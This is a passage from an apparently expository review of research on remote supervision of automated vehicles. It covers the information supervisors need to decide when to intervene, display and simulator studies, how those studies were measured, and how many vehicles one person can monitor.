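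Moving a faulty vehicle out of a motorway lane has risks too. The connection could fail halfway, the vehicle could swerve into the next lane, or the move could surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. So before ordering the move, the supervisor needs to know the state of the steering and brakes, the quality of the connection and what traffic is approaching from behind. Kröger and Brettin stress that their risk levels are illustrative. The levels are expert judgements about private cars, not measurements.

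Lower speeds give the supervisor more time but can also make the scene harder to read. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues point out that in car parks and shared spaces, people may approach from several directions and their intentions are hard to judge. A motorway supervisor may mainly need to see the lanes and the traffic behind, while one watching a car park needs to see all round the vehicle.

On busy roads, information also goes out of date quickly. Tener and Lanir showed seven of their participants an interface design that included a command to follow a chosen vehicle into heavy traffic. One objected that the chosen vehicle would drive away before the operator finished giving the command. Five of the seven preferred to drive manually in this situation. A supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether gaps are appearing that the vehicle could take by itself, since any single gap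 will probably have closed by the time the supervisor acts.

An emergency can make any stop urgent. Tandon and colleagues note that first responders make decisions within seconds, and that contacting a remote operator delays them and adds to their work. A siren detector or a direct call from the crew could therefore be more useful to the supervisor than a detailed explanation of why the vehicle stopped.

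### Weather

Bad weather can affect the vehicle's sensors and the supervisor's view at the same time. If rain or dirt covers a camera that the driving system and the supervisor both rely on, the supervisor may not be able to see what the system has missed. One of Tener and Lanir's participants wanted to switch between day, night, thermal and infrared cameras in poor visibility. Tener and Lanir think this could improve situation awareness, but say these cameras may be too expensive for large robotaxi fleets.

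When a vehicle has stopped for rain, the supervisor also needs to know what weather to expect before sending it on. The live video may show a dry road while rain radar shows another storm two kilometres ahead. If the vehicle continues, it might have to stop again in a worse place.

When a vehicle stops for bad weather, its location can matter more to a supervisor than when the weather will improve. Tandon and colleagues report that several automated vehicles in Austin pulled over during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A supervisor who knew only that a vehicle had stopped for a storm would have had good reason to wait, and would have needed a map showing the ramp or a view of the traffic behind to see a reason to intervene.

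A storm can stop many vehicles at once, so the supervisor needs to know which are obstructing traffic and which can safely wait. Weather information alone isn't enough to distinguish them, because conditions may be the same for all of them.

### Passengers

An empty vehicle can often wait at the kerb until the road ahead clears, but if the same vehicle on the same road is carrying a passenger who falls ill, the supervisor may have to act at once. When Tener and Lanir's participants discussed contact with passengers, mainly in a scenario with an unwell passenger, 15 of the 17 considered an audio link essential, and 14 also wanted video. One would have asked the passenger whether to wait or send another vehicle, a preference that external cameras cannot show.

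Similar stops can also require different help. In *A Helping Human Hand*, a shuttle's doors may stay open because bulky luggage is blocking them, because the vehicle is too full, or because of a technical fault. A door sensor reports "open" in all three cases. The supervisor needs a view inside to know whether to ask passengers to move the luggage, send another shuttle or call a technician. If dirt covers the interior camera, the supervisor can ask the passengers over an intercom.

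Kalaiyarasan and colleagues suggest that remote staff who assist passengers need only basic vehicle information, such as location, and no specific data about the surroundings. This is probably enough to answer a question about the journey, but not to handle every request. *A Helping Human Hand* includes an emergency in which the remote operator opens the doors between regular stops. The operator would need to see whether a car or bicycle was approaching on that side before letting anyone out.

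A passenger may need help even when the vehicle has stopped as planned. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that parks beside a dropped kerb for a wheelchair user but fails to recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. The vehicle could report a successful arrival even though the passenger could not leave. The supervisor would need a side view of the ramp, or a message from the passenger, to know that the vehicle had stopped in the wrong place.

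## How is a set of information designed and tested?

The information a supervisor needs varies from stop to stop, but a control room has only a few screens to show it on. Designers must choose what to display and then test whether the choice works. Wolf and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich did both in one project.

### From 57 elements to one display

The nine experts in that project first described how a vehicle passes from driving itself to human help and back, then rated the information elements. Wolf and colleagues divided this transition into five stages and merged the experts' accounts into one process. The last column of the table below is inferred from the steps and was not listed by the experts.

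| Stage | What happens | What the supervisor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drives itself | The supervisor waits or does other work | Whether any vehicle has a problem |
| Handover to the supervisor | The vehicle reports a problem and stops, and the supervisor connects and assesses the scene | What the problem is, whether the vehicle has stopped safely, and whether it still needs help |
| Remote help | The supervisor chooses a form of help, and the vehicle approves it | Which forms of help the vehicle offers, and whether it has accepted the instruction |
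| Handover to the vehicle | The vehicle checks that it can drive itself again | Whether self-driving is available, and who controls the vehicle until then |
| Vehicle drives itself again | The supervisor watches, then disconnects | Whether the vehicle is coping and following its planned path |

The supervisor decides whether to intervene during the first handover, and must be ready to do so again after the second. Wolf and colleagues do not specify how the first handover ends. The supervisor might ask to take over after looking at the scene, or the vehicle might switch to remote operation by itself and wait for instructions. If the vehicle switched by itself, it would keep waiting even if the obstacle had gone, so the supervisor could no longer leave it alone.

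The experts rated each item from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary), and some ratings changed between these stages. In the remote assistance group, the camera stream's average rating rose from 1.25 while the vehicle drives itself to 2.00 at the handover, when all four experts considered it necessary. They considered engine speed, oil level and the compass irrelevant throughout.

For the five experts in the remote driving group, elements such as range, occupied seats, the vehicle model and the local time mattered most at the handover.

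Ratings for remote driving were 0.22 higher on average than those for remote assistance. The remote driving group gave more weight to the steering angle, turn signals, sounds inside and outside the vehicle, and highlighting of signs, lights and road users. The assistance group gave more weight to the map, the route and trip information. These differences fit the two jobs, since a remote driver has to react to a sign at once, while an assistant often has to find a way round a problem.

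Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned experts from passenger transport and logistics to the groups. They suspect that the remote driving group included more people from passenger transport, which could explain why it valued communication more highly.

The researchers designed their display for remote assistance only. They considered only elements whose ratings averaged at least 1.00 for the stage in which the supervisor is already helping. This removed more than half of the 57 elements, including the confidence score and the explanation of the system's behaviour, so the later test could not show whether either would help a supervisor decide to intervene. With four raters, a small change in one person's rating could also change which elements were kept. The confidence score would have reached 1.00 if one rater had scored it a single point higher.

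They also left out some elements that had passed the cut-off but had no use in the test. They dropped highlighted traffic lights because the test street had no traffic lights, and collision warnings because no collision could occur.

After listing the information a supervisor needs, designers still have to decide how to display it. In *Remote Operation in a Modern Context*, Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg (2023) developed a display for the driverless trucks of the Swedish company Einride over two rounds of design and testing. Their guidelines treat priority, layout and coding (using colours and symbols to carry meaning) as the main choices. Their final design includes optional panels that can be minimised or maximised.

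### A constant display and a changing one

Wolf and colleagues built two versions of their display: one that always showed every chosen element, and one that showed fewer while the vehicle drove itself and the full set when the supervisor had to help. Both were click-through prototypes, meaning prepared screens that respond to clicks but are not connected to a vehicle. Thirty-six people without experience of remote operation tried both versions online.

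| Result | Constant display | Changing display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to guide the vehicle | 76.7 seconds | 64.8 seconds |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Clicks off the road, all participants | 10 | 14 |
| Participants who preferred it | 4 | 11 |

The differences in time and usability were statistically significant, but everyone used the constant display first, then repeated the same scenario with the changing one. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. Practice may explain most of the time saved, because the researchers timed how long people took to guide the vehicle, and the displays differed only while it drove itself. Twelve participants noticed no difference between the displays. If half had started with the changing display, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

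The experiment also does not test the main risk of a changing display, which is that it shows less during the stage when a supervisor may have to notice a vehicle that has not asked for help. To test whether the missing elements matter, researchers would have to include a vehicle that gets into trouble without reporting it.

The participants' ratings of the elements reflect the same limits. They rated vehicle data higher than the experts did, and rated communication, the map, delay and connection quality lower. Nothing in the prototype depended on a connection, so they had little reason to value a warning that the connection was failing. Four participants said the displays contained too much information, but a trained supervisor might not agree.

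### What click-through prototypes can show

Click-through prototypes take little work to build, and they can show early that people overlook a button or misread a label. In *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021) had experts evaluate the usability of a control-centre display before anyone built a full workplace. *Guiding, Not Driving* (2025) reports the views of 14 experts on the usability of a display for sending commands to vehicles.

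But these prototypes are poor tests of the decision to intervene. In Wolf and colleagues' version, a bad path could not cause a collision. Participants also could not discover that waiting would have been better, because the sequence moved on only when they clicked. A person can therefore complete every step quickly and rate the display highly without making any decision that could turn out wrong.

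Testing with a physical vehicle lets participants make mistakes. In *Effective remote automated vehicle operation*, 16 participants controlled a real miniature vehicle through displays based on previously proposed information requirements. A simulator can also let participants make mistakes, and in full-sized traffic, as long as the simulated vehicle responds to the participant's actions and keeps going when the participant does nothing.

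### A workplace with seven screens

The German Aerospace Center then moved from a click-through prototype to a simulator. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a workplace based closely on the display by Kettwich and colleagues. Three screens at the top showed video from the vehicle. Below them, one screen showed the vehicle's technical state, one listed requests, and one showed a map. The supervisor answered requests on a touchscreen at the bottom.

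Thirty-four people with complete data took part, all with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor. They handled three kinds of request:

- **A puddle.** The vehicle could not interpret the reflections of buildings in the water, and the supervisor gave it clearance to continue.
- **A parked vehicle.** The supervisor set waypoints, a series of points for the vehicle to follow, through the oncoming lane.
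- **A closed road.** The supervisor chose one of several new routes.

Participants handled each request three times, once on its own and twice while doing a memory task. In the memory task, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version). This imitated the load of other work in a control room. The averages below are calculated from the results for the three requests.

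| Average result | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Time from acceptance to completion | 43.5 seconds | 40.6 seconds | 47.4 seconds |
| Self-rated situation awareness, from -5 to 13 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 21 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Schrank and colleagues conclude that additional mental load slowed people down once they had accepted a request. Participants were significantly slower with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but neither condition differed significantly from working without a memory task. The order of the trials may have hidden part of the slowdown, because participants always handled the requests without the memory task first and so had more practice when the load increased.

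The workplace scored 76 out of 100 for usability, between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale. This is good evidence that qualified people can learn to operate it quickly. After exploring the screens for 5 to 10 minutes and a guided run through each request, they could complete all three.

The study is weaker evidence that the workplace helps supervisors decide. The display suggested an action with each request, such as "Give Clearance", and the experimenter had already shown participants how to resolve all three situations. The researchers did not score whether decisions were correct, and every request was necessary. They could have tested decisions by making the puddle too deep to drive through in some trials while the display still suggested giving clearance.

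### Three ways to answer a request

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml), a study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared ways to answer a vehicle's requests rather than sets of information. Eighteen people responded to requests in six recorded street scenes. One screen showed the video, a second showed a fixed dashboard, and a touchscreen showed the road from above with the obstacle as a blue rectangle.

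Participants could respond to each scene in three ways: classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", draw a path around it, or set waypoints.

| Average result | Classify the obstacle | Draw a path | Set waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from acceptance to answer | 28.1 seconds | 33.6 seconds | 36.3 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 21 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| User experience rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

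Classifying the obstacle caused significantly less workload than drawing a path or setting waypoints. Participants liked setting waypoints least and rated drawing a path significantly better. Response times did not differ significantly between the methods. Every participant saw the same six scenes with each method and answered faster as the session went on, so the later answers partly reflect familiarity with the scenes.

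Of the three, classification is closest to the judgement a supervisor makes about a taxi behind a delivery van, because the answer depends on whether the van is likely to move. Nick and colleagues measured speed, effort and preference, but not whether participants classified the obstacles correctly. They tracked eye movements but did not report what participants looked at.

Participants then rated the relevance of each kind of information from 1 to 7. All 18 gave the front view a 7. The mirrors averaged 5.0, speed 2.6, sensor information 2.4, the map 1.7 and passenger information 1.2. No scene involved a passenger problem or a sensor failure, so the ratings mostly reflect what these six scenes required. A designer should not remove passenger information because of its low rating, and Nick and colleagues also call for caution on this point.

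A method that people like for one request may also perform badly when several arrive together. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 participants handled up to four requests at once. They resolved the fewest with trajectory guidance, which the Karlsruhe participants rated highest for user experience. The two designs may have differed in more than the number of requests, but the contrast is a good reason to measure completed work as well as preference.

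### What do the measures measure?

Most of these results come from a small set of standard measures, few of which directly concern the choice between intervening and waiting.

| Measure | How it works | What it can show about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a pause | Researchers stop the scene and compare answers with the facts | Whether the supervisor had the information needed to decide |
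| Self-rated awareness | People rate their understanding and the demands on their attention | Whether the supervisor felt well informed |
| Workload rating | People rate mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | What the decision cost the supervisor |
| Usability rating | People agree or disagree with statements about the system | Whether the display got in the way |
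| Decision accuracy | Researchers compare each choice with the correct one | Whether the supervisor chose correctly |
| Decision time | Researchers time the interval between an event and the choice | Whether the supervisor decided soon enough |

Pausing a scene can show where a supervisor's understanding fails. Researchers could stop the video of the taxi and ask whether the van's driver is in sight, what the taxi is waiting for, and whether it will move within ten seconds. These questions test perception, comprehension and prediction. However, participants also learn from them what to watch for next time. Someone who has just been asked what the taxi is waiting for will probably check the reason for the next stop, even if they would normally have ignored it.

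Self-ratings avoid the interruption but can mislead. Schrank and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, originally developed for pilots. People rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The score is calculated as follows:

*awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

Suppose a supervisor rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5, which gives a score of 8. If the memory task raises demand to 5 and nothing else changes, the score falls to 6, although the supervisor understands the street just as well. The lower scores with the memory task in the German experiment therefore do not prove that participants understood the scenes less well. Wang and colleagues analysed the three parts separately in their vest experiment so that a single total would not hide such differences.

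Low workload is not always a good sign, because a supervisor who has missed an ambulance behind the taxi may find the task easy. A display can also be usable but wrong, since a false message can be clear, well placed and easy to read.

Usability scores can also be hard to compare. The standard questionnaire has ten statements and gives a score from 0 to 100. Nick and colleagues left out one statement, so their scale reached only 90. They considered their score of 66.8 slightly negative, but it is equivalent to about 74 out of 100, close to the 76 for the German Aerospace Center's workplace.

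Decision accuracy measures more directly whether supervisors know when to intervene, but a single percentage can hide important errors. If only 10 of 100 stops need help, a supervisor who never intervenes is right 90% of the time despite missing all 10. Researchers therefore need separate rates for missed and unneeded interventions.

Measured decision times depend on when timing starts and stops. In the German experiment, the time to accept a request ended before the participant had opened the details, and the time to completion included drawing waypoints or choosing a route. The participant made the decision somewhere between those two points. Mutzenich isolated the decision better in the headset experiment by timing only the choice of direction. If a vehicle sends no request, timing should start when it first needs help. An early decision is not always better, because a supervisor who waits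 ten seconds to see whether the van's driver returns may be using the time well.

### A stronger test

Researchers could test whether a piece of information improves the decision by removing it and seeing which errors increase. They could simulate many stops like the taxi's, first running each one with nobody intervening to see whether the taxi needed help. It needed help if it did not drive off within an acceptable time, which should be shorter when an ambulance is waiting.

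They then show trained supervisors these stops, some with the full display and some with one element missing. Each supervisor can intervene at any point or leave the taxi alone. The order of the displays varies between supervisors so that practice does not favour any one display. Some pairs of stops should look alike at first, such as two taxis behind the same van when only one has correctly classified the van as parked.

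The results might look like this invented example:

| Display | Intervenes when help is needed | Intervenes when help is not needed | Ability to tell the stops apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full display | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Without the reason for the stop | 70% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Without the timer | 65% | 5% | 2.0 |

The last column uses *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory that separates how well people distinguish two kinds of event from how readily they respond. The formula is *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *H* is the rate at which the supervisor intervenes when the vehicle needs help, *F* is the rate when it doesn't, and *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. A value of zero means the supervisor intervenes equally often in both cases.

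In the example, removing the reason for the stop makes supervisors worse at recognising which taxis need help. Removing the timer hardly affects that ability but makes them more reluctant to intervene. If 10 of 100 stops need help, supervisors with the full display miss 2 and make 9 unneeded interventions. Without the timer, they miss 3.5 on average and make 4.5 unneeded interventions. Leaving out the timer is therefore better unless a missed intervention is more than three times as harmful as an unneeded one.

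If one stop in ten needs help, a participant in such a test has to see 200 stops to encounter 20 that do. At a minute each, that takes more than three hours for one version of the display. The test would be quicker if half the stops needed help, but participants would learn to expect trouble and might intervene more readily than they would at work.

Removing one element at a time can also miss cases where two elements give overlapping information. If the message reads "waiting for the vehicle ahead" and the planned path ends behind the van, a supervisor may manage when either one is removed but not when both are. Researchers would therefore need to remove some elements in pairs. Because 57 elements make 1,596 pairs, they could start with pairs of the few elements that would most plausibly change a decision, such as the reason for the stop, the planned path, the timer and the rear view.

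### Which studies come close?

| Study | What differed between conditions | Stops that needed no help | Errors in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Amount shown while the vehicle drives itself | No | Not measured |
| Schrank and colleagues | Mental load | No | Not measured |
| Nick and colleagues | Way of answering | No | Not measured |
| Mutzenich | Headset or monitor | No | Wrong directions |
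| Bogg and Birrell | Amber alert present or absent | Yes | Missed and unneeded interventions |

Bogg and Birrell come closest, but each participant saw only four stops without the alert, two meant to prompt an intervention and two not. A participant's intervention rate for either kind could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the experiment gives a rough idea of the effect's direction but not a precise estimate of its size.

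Other research has examined individual elements of information separately, but has not tested how supervisors decide when a vehicle needs intervention. Schrank, in *A matter of perspective?*, examined camera angles and data overlays for remote assistance. No single angle was best in every situation, but the overlays compensated for poor visibility in bad weather. This supports testing an element in several situations before deciding to show it all the time.

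*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reports a simulator study in which 48 drivers faced failures that the driving system did not announce. Although the drivers were inside the vehicle, the study is a useful model for remote supervision when a vehicle does not request help. The displays showed what the system perceived, its planned manoeuvre, or both. Those showing only what the system perceived improved situation awareness, which was associated with better takeovers. Those that included the planned manoeuvre increased only trust, whether or not they also showed what the system perceived.

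The result shows why researchers should test combinations as well as single elements. Remote supervisors may still need to see the planned manoeuvre, however. A driver on board a moving car can feel it brake or start to turn, while a supervisor looking at a stopped taxi may have no other way to learn whether it will go round the van.

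## How much information can one supervisor follow across several vehicles?

Most display experiments involve one vehicle at a time, but companies save on staff only if each supervisor is responsible for several. A supervisor may need only five facts to judge whether the taxi behind the delivery van needs help. With ten vehicles in similar trouble, the supervisor would have to follow fifty facts, and some would change while they were looking at another vehicle.

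### What changes with more vehicles

Suppose a supervisor needs five seconds to look at a vehicle and judge whether it needs help, about as long as Mutzenich's participants took to choose a direction. Checking ten vehicles then takes 50 seconds. A vehicle that gets stuck just after the supervisor checks it may stand for 45 seconds while the supervisor checks the other nine. Coloured borders and timers let the supervisor skip vehicles that seem to be driving normally, but the supervisor would also skip a stuck vehicle if its border wrongly showed that it was driving normally.

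Supervisors must also rebuild their situation awareness each time they return to a vehicle. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* points out that remote supervisors start with little knowledge of a scene, and someone who switches between ten vehicles has this problem many times an hour. They may remember that a van's driver went into a building but not which taxi was behind that van. The live picture doesn't show whether a light has turned green once or three times since they last looked. A display for several vehicles therefore needs a short history of each one, which someone watching a single vehicle could remember.

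A supervisor with more vehicles is also more likely to face several alerts at once. In Bogg and Birrell's fleet-monitoring simulation, about every ten minutes each vehicle made a stop designed to prompt an intervention, and these stops lasted 51 seconds on average. The table shows how often such stops would overlap if they occurred at random and ran their full length.

| Vehicles | Average time between these stops | Chance that another is under way when one begins |
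|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 min 20 s | 16% |
| 5 | 2 min | 30% |
| 7 | 1 min 26 s | 41% |
| 9 | 1 min 7 s | 51% |

With nine vehicles, the supervisor would often have to decide which one to deal with first. That requires information about urgency, such as whether a stopped vehicle is blocking a lane. Rudin and colleagues suggest a separate voice channel for each vehicle, so a person monitoring three would have at least three channels that could compete for their attention.

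### Three to nine vehicles

Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* attributes much of this spread to experiments that mixed watching vehicles with helping them. Bogg and Birrell therefore had their participants only watch the vehicles and left any help to another operator.

According to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles. The university reports that participants watching about five could react quickly and stay alert without feeling overwhelmed. They took 13 seconds on average to respond to a possible problem. Participants' situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, calling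 for help that the vehicles did not need.

The two accounts differ on how well participants handled nine vehicles. According to the paper's abstract, they could handle temporary surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance, but the university reports that performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true if the drop was noticeable but too inconsistent to be statistically significant among 24 people. Either way, nine vehicles is a doubtful basis for planning a normal shift.

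The figure of five is also approximate, because Bogg and Birrell tested only fleets of three, five, seven and nine. The best number could be four or six. Awareness peaked at five vehicles, but that does not show that supervising more is unsafe. Bogg and Birrell also divided a single screen equally among the vehicles, so participants with larger fleets had both more to watch and smaller pictures.

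Participants supervising three vehicles may have intervened unnecessarily because they had too little to do and were looking for something. But people with fewer vehicles also have more time to notice each long stop, so they have more opportunities to intervene wrongly. Someone with nine may leave a waiting vehicle alone because they understand why it is waiting, or because they haven't noticed it. Awareness peaked at five vehicles, which suggests that better understanding at least partly explains the difference.

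The task left out most of what happens after a supervisor spots a problem. Participants handed vehicles over only hypothetically, so they did not have to brief a colleague, speak to passengers or check later that the vehicle was moving again. Including this work would change the result considerably. In the German Aerospace Center's simulator, accepting and completing a request took about 50 seconds. At the rate of problems in the Coventry experiment, spending 50 seconds on each one would occupy a supervisor for about 42% of the time with five vehicles and 75% with nine, leaving only the remaining time to monitor the rest of the fleet.

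The trials were also short and eventful. Vehicles in service may need help much less often than every ten minutes, which would give a supervisor more time to watch each one but make it harder to stay alert for a whole shift.

### Ten trucks

Participants in a Swedish simulator study supervised more vehicles and had a wider range of tasks. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (2023), Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues asked 15 people at the truck maker Scania to look after ten automated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. The participants had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond to messages and alerts. They worked at a desk with a mouse and keyboard, and moved to another with a steering wheel when a truck needed remote driving.

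The trucks encountered five kinds of event. A puddle and a loading dock required remote driving, a bathtub in the road required permission to cross a side line, and a faulty sensor required a safe stop. Roadworks caused delays but required no action.

Participants made little use of the map. They preferred a diagram showing the time between trucks, because trucks travelled at different speeds on the motorway and in the hubs, so a short distance on the map could mean a long wait. The diagram suited spacing trucks evenly, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a single truck was stuck.

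Alerts worked less well. Several participants missed some, even though each one appeared in three places and came with a sound. They also wanted the alerts ranked, so they would know when to drop one task for another. Andersson and colleagues argue that the ranking should reflect a problem's effect on the whole operation as well as the state of the truck. For example, a truck with a minor fault at the entrance to a hub may soon hold up several others, so it could be more urgent than one with a serious fault in a lay-by.

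Several participants thought they could monitor ten trucks without difficulty as long as nothing else went wrong at the same time. They worried about simultaneous problems and about one problem causing others. Their concerns are a useful warning about peak load, but the study is weak evidence that ten trucks are manageable, because the researchers tested no other fleet size and most participants developed automated or remotely operated vehicles for a living.

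The results for ten trucks in Sweden and five cars in Coventry are compatible because the participants monitored the vehicles in different ways. The Coventry participants followed a separate video for every vehicle and had to notice some problems unaided. The Scania participants could follow ten rows in a list and open a truck's cameras when they needed them. Some were still bored within a session of about an hour and a half, and several expected the job to become boring in the long run. Andersson and colleagues conclude that designers should expect supervisors' attention to lapse and help them catch up when something happens.

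### Up to four requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* measured the peak load that the Scania participants worried about. In its experiment, 23 participants guided one to four vehicles through motorway roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had two minutes to resolve them. They could keep two vehicles on screen, one to guide and one to watch, while the others waited in a list.

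Participants missed more requests as the number of requests rose. Stopped vehicles also waited longer for attention, which the researchers call neglected time. The average workload rating on a 20-point scale was 5.5 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants with several requests spent about 30% of their viewing time on the second vehicle and only a few percent on the list. They could therefore easily miss a change in a vehicle further down the list.

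How participants guided the vehicles made a large difference. The researchers calculated the minimum number of inputs needed for one request at the normal zoom level, which can be used to work out the time available for each input when four requests arrive together.

| Way of guiding the vehicle | Inputs per request | Time per input with four requests | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
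| Choose a path the vehicle suggests | 3 | 10 seconds | 6.1 |
| Set waypoints | 7 | 4.3 seconds | 8.0 |
| Draw a path | 10 | 3 seconds | 9.7 |

Participants could zoom out and use fewer inputs, but the table helps explain why drawing paths worked so badly with four vehicles. The number of vehicles one supervisor can handle depends partly on how much of the work each vehicle does. If a vehicle suggests a good path, the supervisor can return to the others sooner.

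*Introducing ROADS* suggests that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and favours two because satisfaction was supposedly highest with two. This seems to be a misreading of the scale, on which lower scores meant greater satisfaction. The reported average was 0.47 with two requests and −0.86 with one, so participants were less satisfied with two.

Every vehicle in this experiment needed help, and participants were young, rested and free of other duties. The results show how quickly delays build up when requests arrive together, but not whether people under pressure get worse at recognising vehicles they should leave alone.

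### An overview that opens into detail

One way to limit how much a supervisor must follow is to show a few details about every vehicle and more about one when the supervisor selects it. The overview only has to help the supervisor choose which vehicle to check, so it could show whether each one is moving, how long it has been stopped, the reported reason for the stop, what it is blocking and whether a colleague is already dealing with it. Selecting a vehicle would open the live video, a recording from before the stop, the planned path and any faults.

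Participants using the Scania display did not need to sort or filter the list with ten trucks, but Andersson and colleagues expect larger fleets to require it. A supervisor might then see only delayed vehicles or only those in one area.

Filtering makes the choice of overview information more important, because a supervisor may never look closely at a vehicle that seems normal. Suppose the taxi behind the delivery van reports "waiting in traffic". An overview that relies on this message will group the taxi with dozens of vehicles that really are waiting in traffic. The overview therefore needs signs of trouble that don't depend on the vehicle's own diagnosis, such as a stop much longer than usual for that street or a growing delay. In the truck study, delays in the vehicle list were the only notice of the roadworks.

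Rudin and colleagues propose a database of locations where incidents are frequent, which could prompt a supervisor to watch a vehicle more closely as it approaches one. The supervisor would then begin to understand the scene before anything went wrong. The database would help with known trouble spots, such as a difficult junction that the fleet crosses every day, but not with new hazards, such as a water main that has just burst.

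### A fleet manager and an operator

Another way is to divide the work between two people, as in Schwindt and colleagues' split between dispatcher and teleoperator. Wolf and colleagues' control-centre framework has a similar split between a fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles, and a remote operator, who deals with one at a time. They cite Dix and colleagues' argument that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at once, because building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. The person helping the taxi past the van would lose track of the other vehicles. In a small fleet, one person might still do both jobs, but would switch from manager to operator when taking over a vehicle.

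The table combines Wolf and colleagues' division of tasks with the information that each role seems to need.

| | Fleet manager | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Which vehicle needs attention first, and from whom | Whether this vehicle needs help, and what kind |
| What they must see | Status, location, time standing and delay of every vehicle, requests and who has taken them, traffic and closures | Live and recent video, reason for the stop, planned path, faults, local map |
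| What they must pass on | Which vehicle, why it caused concern, how long it has stood, and how urgent it is | Acceptance of the case, whether help was needed, how long the road will stay blocked, and when the vehicle drives itself again |

The fleet manager should pass on what prompted the concern as well as the conclusion. An operator who hears only that a vehicle is "stuck" may assume it needs help and start planning a route. If the message is "stationary for 90 seconds, reason unclear", the operator still has reason to check whether the vehicle is about to move.

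Fleet managers also need to hear what happened after they passed a vehicle to an operator. A manager who never learns that the vehicle drove off before the operator did anything cannot learn to wait longer next time. The Coventry participants did not get this feedback, because their task ended when they passed a vehicle on.

Dividing the work between a fleet manager and an operator takes time. If the fleet manager needs 13 seconds to notice a problem, and the operator needs 7 seconds to accept it and another 5 to choose a direction, 25 seconds pass before the vehicle receives an instruction. This total is a rough guide because the figures come from three different experiments. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vehicle always reaches a suitable safe stop, where the delay may not matter, but it could matter a great deal if the vehicle has stopped in a motorway lane.

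A fleet manager could save time by ordering a simple intervention, such as a safe stop, without involving an operator. Wolf and colleagues consider this possible but doubt whether an overview of the fleet would give the manager enough awareness to do so. Ordering a stop requires knowing what is behind the vehicle, which a row in a list of vehicles would not show.

### The dispute over large fleets

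Some commercial models propose that one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review by Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, argues that the gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate is widening. Its reasons include divided attention, delay and unreliable connections, which weaken supervisors' awareness and add to their workload. The researchers therefore want the debate to focus on the conditions under which remote operation should be used, rather than on whether it is technically possible. The number of vehicles per person also affects profits, since an on-board safety driver requires one employee per vehicle, as the safety researcher Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*.

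Supervisors who only answer requests don't have to watch every vehicle. Waymo works this way and has far fewer assistance staff on duty than vehicles on the road. Rudin and colleagues find that placing requests in a queue for whoever is free requires fewer staff for the same fleet than assigning each person a fixed group of vehicles, but provides "less active vehicle oversight".

The reply is right about workload. If thirty vehicles each sent one request an hour, and each request took a minute to answer, one supervisor would be busy only half the time and would never have to follow thirty scenes at once.

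Waiting times still limit the size of the fleet. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

*wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 30 vehicles, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is one minute. With 54 vehicles, *u* is 0.9 and the average wait is nine minutes. Several supervisors sharing a queue would shorten waits, but not if an event like San Francisco's power cut made many vehicles request help at once.

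The reply also assumes that a vehicle detects its own trouble early enough for help to be useful. The engineering definition of remote assistance, as Shi and colleagues quote it, starts from a similar assumption, since assistance is "event-driven" and begins when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. But the taxi that has mistaken the parked van for queueing traffic will not request help, so it never enters the supervisors' queue, however many of them are free.

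The occasional manual checks that Rudin and colleagues suggest would catch some of these cases. But if a supervisor spent ten seconds on each of 30 vehicles every ten minutes, the checks would take half of their time, and the requests in the example above would take the rest. A vehicle that got stuck without asking for help would still wait about five minutes on average for its next check, which is too long if it is blocking an ambulance. Rudin and colleagues also mention having a separate team look for vehicles that need an intervention but have not prompted one. Supervisors could then still work through a queue of requests, but the separate team would face the same limits as the people in Coventry.

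Answering requests can also carry more responsibility than the reply suggests. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, objects to companies' claims that their remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. An assistant may have to decide whether a traffic light is red or whether the vehicle may pass a stopped school bus, and a supervisor with a long queue has a reason to rush these decisions.

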